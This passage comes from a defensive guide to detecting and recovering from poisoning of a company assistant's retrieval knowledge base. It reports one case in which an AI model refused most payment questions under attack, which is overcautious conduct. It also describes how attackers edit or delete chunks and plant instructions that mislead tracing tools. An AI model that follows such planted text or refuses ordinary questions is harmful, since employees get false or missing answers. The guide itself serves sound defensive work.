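If the agent can only propose changes, its summary goes through the same approval steps as an analyst's edit. The reviewer also has to see the original email, because the summary leaves out clues that the email is suspicious, such as a misspelled sender address. And the system should count both the agent and the employee whose inbox it reads as authors, so that the employee can't approve a rule the agent took from that inbox.

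Withholding direct write rights also delays genuine updates. If the supplier had really written that its invoices would have a new format from Monday, the agent with direct write rights would have told everyone at 9:01, while the other agent's colleagues would have waited until 11:00 to find out.

Proposal-only rights also don't remove false information from the agent's private notes. The agent may still have the false rule in its memory for the employee who received the email, and repeat it when she next asks about that supplier. The company can prevent this by making the agent answer payment questions only from the approved collection, even for its own user. When the head of accounts rejects a proposal, the system should also delete the private note that came from the same email.

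## Finding a bad write and undoing it

An approval gate makes a false rule less likely to reach the index, but a reviewer can still miss one changed word, and a thief can still find a key that nobody listed. The invented company then has to notice the bad write, find everything else the same thief changed, and restore the correct text. How well it does this depends mostly on the records it was already keeping.

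### What to record before anything goes wrong

The company needs a log of writes and a log of answers. The write log covers every change to the knowledge base, including changes to labels, prompts, aliases and search settings. Each entry contains:

- the identity that made the change, and the time
- the chunk or setting, with its full content before and after
- the approval that allowed the change, if there was one
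- the ingestion run that carried it, with the parser version and chunk size

A log entry without the old content would show that somebody updated "bank-details-2" at 14:10, but nobody could use it to restore the sentence about phoning the supplier. Storing both the old and new text takes little space. If the 400 documents that change each day have six chunks each, and the two versions of a chunk together take 4 kilobytes, the log grows by about 10 megabytes a day.

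The ingestion program shouldn't be the only thing that writes this log, because a thief who uses its key from another machine would leave no entry. In PostgreSQL, a database trigger can copy the old and new row elsewhere at every change. Pinecone's event log doesn't cover changes to single chunks. A company using Pinecone could compare all chunks with the previous night's copy, which would show what had changed but not who changed it.

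Nobody who can write to the index should be able to alter the log. The database can send each entry straight to a separate system, through an account that can only add entries. That system can also chain the entries together with hashes:

$$h_n=H(h_{n-1}\,\|\,e_n)$$

Here $e_n$ is the new entry, $h_{n-1}$ is the hash stored with the previous one, and the bars mean joining the two. If a thief rewrites entry 500, its hash and every later hash will no longer match the stored values. A thief with full control of the log system could recalculate them all, so the auditor should save the latest hash outside that system every hour. The chain doesn't help detect a write that never reached the log, so the company still needs to check every night that the index matches the result of replaying the logged writes.

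The answer log records what the assistant read each time it answered. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a tracing system that saves the ranked list of retrieved chunks, the exact passages in the prompt, their positions, the full prompt and the reply. The company should add the time, the user and the version of each chunk. The version matters because an edited chunk keeps its identifier, so a log with only identifiers would not show the edit to the bank-details chunk.

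Employees' questions can be private, so few people should be able to read this log. But the company shouldn't delete it quickly. If it keeps answers for seven days and an attack goes unnoticed for nine, it can't tell who received a false answer in the first two days.

### Signs of a bad write

Unusual volume is the easiest sign to measure and the easiest for an attacker to avoid. The attack that edits one chunk and deletes another takes only two writes out of about 2,400 that day. Unusual hours are a little better as a sign. The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt came at about 3:15 a.m., and a rule that flags writes outside working hours would have caught it. The same rule would also flag backup jobs and developers on call, and it would miss an attacker who waits until 2 p.m. A rule that flags 1% of legitimate writes produces 24 false alarms a day, or nearly 9,000 a year, and there may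 be no real attack in that year.

The lack of a matching approval is a much stronger sign of a bad write in the payments collection, where every change needs approval. The main legitimate exceptions are emergency repairs, which the company can look up. This check can still raise false alarms, since a parser update could make all 3,000 payment chunks differ from their approved text overnight. It would also miss a false rule that a thief approved with a stolen signing key. It is of little use in the other collections, where most changes enter without a reviewer.

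Fixed test questions can reveal an attack that adds no text. Every night, a program runs a few hundred questions about payments through the search and saves the top five chunks for each. If the thief deletes or relabels the two chunks about phoning the supplier and they disappear from the results, the company knows the next morning. The program has to compare the text as well as the ranking, since an edited chunk may keep its rank. Honest edits also change the results. If 3% of 300 lists change on an ordinary night, somebody has nine lists to read, which might take 20 minutes. The test won't detect an attack that affects only questions outside the set.

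User complaints are probably the last sign of a bad write, so a week without them is weak evidence that the answers are right. The clerk asks about new bank details because she doesn't know the rule, so she is unlikely to notice a false one. The first complaint may come from a supplier who hasn't been paid.

Some models may also fail in a way that users don't report as an error. Cui and Liu ran five poisoning attacks on six models. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini repeated a planted answer for only 3% to 10% of questions, but it declined to answer 88% to 97%. Some of those refusals may be ordinary caution, but if an assistant that normally answers payment questions suddenly declines them, the company should look at the chunks it retrieved.

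It would be better to find planted text before anyone asks about it. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes TRACE, which doesn't need a reported error and looks for the words in a document that would force a particular answer. In its developers' own comparison, TRACE was more accurate and faster than RAGForensics, an earlier tracing tool.

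### From a wrong answer to the passages behind it

With both logs in place, an investigator can trace a bad write mostly by looking things up. The investigator opens the clerk's answer, notes the five chunks and their versions, and checks the write log to see which of them changed recently and who changed them. This takes a few minutes and doesn't need a language model. Tracing tools help when a log is missing or when too many chunks have changed to read them all.

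*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a tool that starts from a question and the wrong answer a user reported. It retrieves the top five passages for the question and shows them one at a time to a language model, which decides whether each passage pushes towards that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. The tool removes the passages that do, retrieves the next ones, and continues until it has found five that don't.

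The researchers tested RAGForensics on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, using three attacks that planted five passages per question. They collected 50 wrong answers for each combination of attack and question set. RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly. At worst, it flagged 2.7% of legitimate passages and missed 3.2% of planted ones. If it examines five legitimate passages per answer, a 2.7% rate means it wrongly flags one passage for about every seven answers it traces.

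Attackers who knew about the tool didn't do much better. In one test they added a sentence claiming that the passage led to the correct answer, and in another they put the correct answer into the false passage. The tool still missed fewer than 5% of planted passages. But it can't trace attacks that cause random wrong answers instead of one chosen answer.

Most of the same researchers found a bigger weakness in RAGForensics when they built a second tool, RAGOrigin. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) retested RAGForensics on four attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, RAGForensics missed 54% to 87% of the planted texts because instructions inside those texts misled the model judging them. After the researchers removed the texts it flagged, the attacks still worked for 55% to 97% of questions across five question sets.

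RAGOrigin relies less on a model's opinion. It works in three steps:

1. It ranks all the texts by similarity to the question and splits them into groups of five. It gives the model one group at a time and notes whether the wrong answer comes back. It stops once half of the groups have failed to produce that answer.
2. It gives every text in those groups a score, the average of three measures: how similar its embedding is to the question's, how well the text predicts the question, and how well it predicts the wrong answer.
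3. It sorts the texts into two clusters by score and treats the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned.

In the attack that plants five false chunks, those five would be the first group, and the second would contain the genuine procedure. The second group wouldn't produce the false rule, so the tool would stop there, having scored only ten of the company's 1 million chunks.

The researchers tested RAGOrigin on seven datasets and 15 attacks. The main tests used 100 wrong answers for each attack and dataset. The tool flagged at most 3% of legitimate texts and missed less than 1% of planted ones. When planted texts misled the model only in pairs, it flagged at most 4% of legitimate texts and missed at most 2% of planted ones. Removing the flagged texts cut the success rate of the main attacks to 1% or less. A trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors. The tool also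 worked when the researchers added ten relevant texts per question after the wrong answer, which is useful because a real knowledge base keeps changing.

These results are very good, but the tests used planted text and public question sets, and the assistants used GPT-4o mini and other models from 2024 or earlier.

A wrong answer can have causes other than poisoning. Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model the same question without any documents. If it makes the same mistake, the cause is probably its training, and this test recognised 97% of such cases. The test is less useful for questions about a private procedure, because almost any specific answer must come from a document. It can't show whether that document is a false rule written by a thief or a real rule from 2019 that should have been archived.

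Someone can also misuse the tools by filing a false report. Suppose an attacker reports "Phone the supplier first" as a wrong answer. RAGForensics checks only whether a passage supports the reported answer, so it would flag the genuine procedure. If the system then deleted flagged chunks automatically, anyone with access to a feedback button could remove the company's most important safeguard. The researchers recommend that a person check reports. The company should also give the tracing program read-only access, so it can propose deletions but not make them.

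### When the attacker edited or deleted an honest chunk

Suppose the thief changed one sentence in the bank-details procedure. A tracing tool might well find the chunk, since it now supports the false answer. But removing the chunk would also remove the rest of the procedure, so the company has to restore the old text from the write log.

Cui and Liu address part of this problem with RAGCharacter, a method for finding the exact words responsible for a wrong answer. It hides one chunk of the saved prompt at a time and runs the model again to see whether the wrong answer goes away. It then does the same with sentences and phrases inside the worst chunk, and finally keeps halving the phrase. On Natural Questions, at most 13% of the text it marked was clean on average, compared with more than 92% for methods that mark whole passages. On MS MARCO, its figure rose to 23% for the hardest attack.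 All five attacks in the test added new passages, so how well it works on an edited procedure is still unknown. A write log that contains the old and new text would show exactly which words changed.

Deletion is harder to trace, because the wrong answer results from text that is no longer there. Suppose the thief deleted both chunks about phoning, and the assistant now tells the clerk just to enter the new account number. RAGForensics could flag a legitimate chunk that explains how to enter an account number. RAGOrigin always sorts the texts into two clusters and labels one of them poisoned, so it would mislabel at least one legitimate chunk. Removing that chunk would make the answers worse.

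*Who Taught the Lie?* includes a test in which an attacker removes every text with the correct answer and plants false ones. RAGOrigin still classified at least 99% of texts correctly, which shows that deletions don't help an attacker hide planted text. The test doesn't cover noticing or reversing a deletion.

The investigator searches the answer log for the last time somebody asked a similar question and got the right answer, then compares the list of chunks logged for that answer with the list for the wrong one. Two chunks appear only in the older list. The write log shows who deleted them and what they contained.

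### The recovery procedure in order

As soon as an alarm looks real, the person on call should stop the assistant from answering payment questions. The company then has time to work through these steps:

1. Stop ingestion. Turn off every sync and every program that can write, and copy the index, the settings and the logs as they are now. Without that copy, the cleanup will destroy evidence of what the thief did.
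2. Revoke the identity. Disable the stolen account, end its open sessions and replace every key it could read. Remove any accounts or rights that the thief created with it.
3. Find all its writes. Search the write log from the earliest date on which the thief could have had the account, which may be weeks before the first wrong answer. Include source files, labels, settings and approvals.
4. Choose between reversing those writes one by one and restoring a snapshot of the whole index.
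5. Rebuild the affected collection from approved source documents.
6. Clear every cache.
7. Run the fixed test questions again, compare the results with those from before the attack, and repeat the permission tests. Then turn ingestion back on, one collection at a time.

Stopping ingestion comes first because it takes seconds, while finding every key can take hours. But it doesn't block a thief who writes directly to the index, so two people should start the first two steps at the same time. The company must finish both before restoring anything, or the thief can poison the clean copy.

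In step 4, reversing single writes makes sense if the log is complete and the company knows which identity to look for. Suppose the stolen developer account made 31 writes in nine days, and the developer recognises 29 of them as her own repairs. She may be wrong about one, so it is safer to reverse all 31 and put the 29 through approval again, which takes about two hours at four minutes per approval. Restoring a snapshot is better if the log has gaps, or if the thief had an owner's rights and could have turned the trigger off.

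Undoing a write is harder if somebody has since edited the same document. If the thief changed the procedure in SharePoint and an analyst then corrected a phone extension, her version contains both the correction and the false rule. No program can safely decide what to keep, so the head of accounts has to read the original, the thief's version and the analyst's.

The rebuild in step 5 comes after either choice because it removes direct edits that nobody found. Somebody has to correct the source documents first, or the next sync will bring the false rule back.

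Repairing the index does not remove false answers from caches, which are easy to forget. Many systems save answers to common questions so that they don't have to pay to generate them again. Other servers may also hold unrepaired copies of the index. In open chats, the model reads the earlier conversation and may repeat a false rule from it.

### Snapshots, versioned tables and full rebuilds

A versioned table builds on the insert-only setup that PostgreSQL allows. Each new version of a chunk is a new row, and a deletion is a row that marks the chunk as gone. Every row records its date and the identity that wrote it, so an administrator can undo an attack by telling the system to ignore the attacker's rows.

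The times in the next table are rough guesses for the invented company, assuming an attack that began nine days ago. The rebuild time is based on an assumed embedding speed of 50 chunks a second.

| | Nightly snapshot | Versioned table | Full rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | About an hour | Minutes | 5.6 hours for all 1 million chunks, one minute for the 3,000 payment chunks |
| Honest changes lost | About 3,600, or 45 if the company restores only the payments collection | None, except edits made on top of false text | None, if they are all in the source documents |
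| Brings poison back if | The thief was already writing when the system took the snapshot | The thief also used an identity nobody suspects | The false text is in a source document |

The most serious mistake with snapshots is keeping too few. If the company keeps seven nightly copies and finds the attack after nine days, every copy contains the false rule. Keeping daily copies for a month and monthly copies for a year would cost more but would usually leave a clean one. Before restoring a copy, the company should run the test questions on it. It also has to store the copies where writers can't delete them.

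Restoring a snapshot loses the changes made since it was taken. A company with a good write log can recover most of them by replaying the legitimate ones after the restore. For 3,600 documents with six chunks each, this takes about seven minutes of processing.

Restoring from a versioned table is the fastest way to undo a bad write and loses the least data, but it works only if the account that made the write can't erase old rows. An attacker who steals the table owner's credentials could delete the history along with the current text. The table also grows with every edit, and a bug in the filter that selects current versions could bring outdated text back into answers.

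A versioned table plus a rebuild from approved documents seems best for the payments collection, because it is small and somebody has checked every source. The 900,000 general chunks don't have approved sources, so a rebuild would copy whatever is in SharePoint today, including any false page a thief has saved there. The company needs snapshots with a long history for those chunks.

### How much damage each day adds

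The number of wrong answers depends on how long the false text stays in use:

$$W=qs(D+R)$$

Here $q$ is the number of relevant questions a day, $s$ is the share the assistant answers wrongly, $D$ is the number of days until somebody notices the attack, and $R$ is the number of days the assistant keeps answering during the repair. If the assistant gets 200 relevant questions a day and answers 90% of them wrongly, an attack that goes unnoticed for nine days causes 1,620 wrong answers in that time.

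The figure of 1,620 is close to the worst case because it assumes that the false text affects every question about paying suppliers. If it affects only the 20 a day about new bank details, the total is 162. If it affects all of them but the model follows it one time in ten, the total is 180.

The next table compares ways to reduce the damage in the 200-question case. It counts eight working hours as a day.

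| Detection | Repair | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| After nine days | Eight hours, assistant keeps answering | 1,800 |
| After nine days | One hour, assistant keeps answering | About 1,640 |
| After nine days | Any length, payment answers blocked | 1,620 |
| After one day | Eight hours, assistant keeps answering | 360 |
| After one day | Any length, payment answers blocked | 180 |

Making the repair eight times as fast prevents about 160 wrong answers, while noticing the attack after one day instead of nine prevents 1,440. The nightly test questions could reveal the attack within a day with about 20 minutes of reading daily, so the company should set them up before paying for faster restores.

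Blocking payment answers at the first credible alarm also works better than a fast repair, and it takes almost no preparation. However, employees get no answers to their payment questions during the repair, which would leave 200 questions unanswered if it took eight hours.

Restore speed matters more once detection is quick. If the company notices an attack within an hour but leaves the assistant running during an eight-hour repair, the assistant gives about 180 of the roughly 200 wrong answers during the repair. Restore speed also matters when an attacker deletes so much that the assistant is useless until somebody restores the knowledge base.

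### What a rollback can't undo

A rollback doesn't recover money already sent to a thief's account. A bank can sometimes stop or recall a recent payment, so the finance team should start trying to recover payments while the engineers are still at step 1. The answer log shows who asked about new bank details. These people received about 160 false answers in nine days, and the team has to check each change of account by phoning the supplier on the old number, starting with the largest payments. At ten minutes a call, this takes about 27 hours of work.

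Employees also copy answers into emails, training slides and wiki pages. If the wiki feeds the knowledge base, an honest employee's page about "the new email rule" will put the false rule back into the index, with no connection to the thief's account. The company should search all its sources for the false wording and close paraphrases before it turns ingestion back on. Agents may also have saved the rule in their own notes, which restoring the index doesn't change.

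Some people will remember the wrong rule. An employee who learned on the second day that an email is enough has no reason to ask again. The company therefore has to write to everyone who received a false answer and state both the false rule and the correct one, because a general notice about "an issue with the assistant" wouldn't stop anyone from paying the wrong account.

### A restore drill

A backup that nobody has restored may not work. The company can test the whole procedure every three months on a copy of the system, so that no employee ever receives a false answer. The auditor uses a test account to make five bad writes without telling the recovery team what they are:

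- an edit to one sentence of the bank-details procedure
- the deletion of the staff guide's chunk about phoning the supplier
- a label that marks a genuine document as superseded
- a false page about supplier payments in a marketing folder
- a change to a search setting

The auditor also makes 50 harmless changes, some from the same account, and then waits. The nightly checks run on the copy as they do in production, so the drill measures how long both detection and repair take. After the first alarm, the team starts timing and works through the seven steps.

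The fictional company passes if the first alarm comes within one working day, the team blocks payment answers within 15 minutes of that alarm, and the payments collection is back in service within four hours. The team must also find all five bad writes and keep all 50 harmless changes. Every test question must retrieve the same text as before the attack, except where the harmless changes explain the difference. The test account's old key must no longer work, and the team's list of affected answers must match the auditor's.

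Finding four of the five writes counts as a failure, since the fifth would still mislead people. The time limits are more a matter of judgement, and a company whose assistant gives medical advice would want shorter ones. Once a year the auditor should make the drill harder, for example by planting the false text before the oldest snapshot or removing a day from the write log. The team then has to notice that its usual method won't work and choose another.
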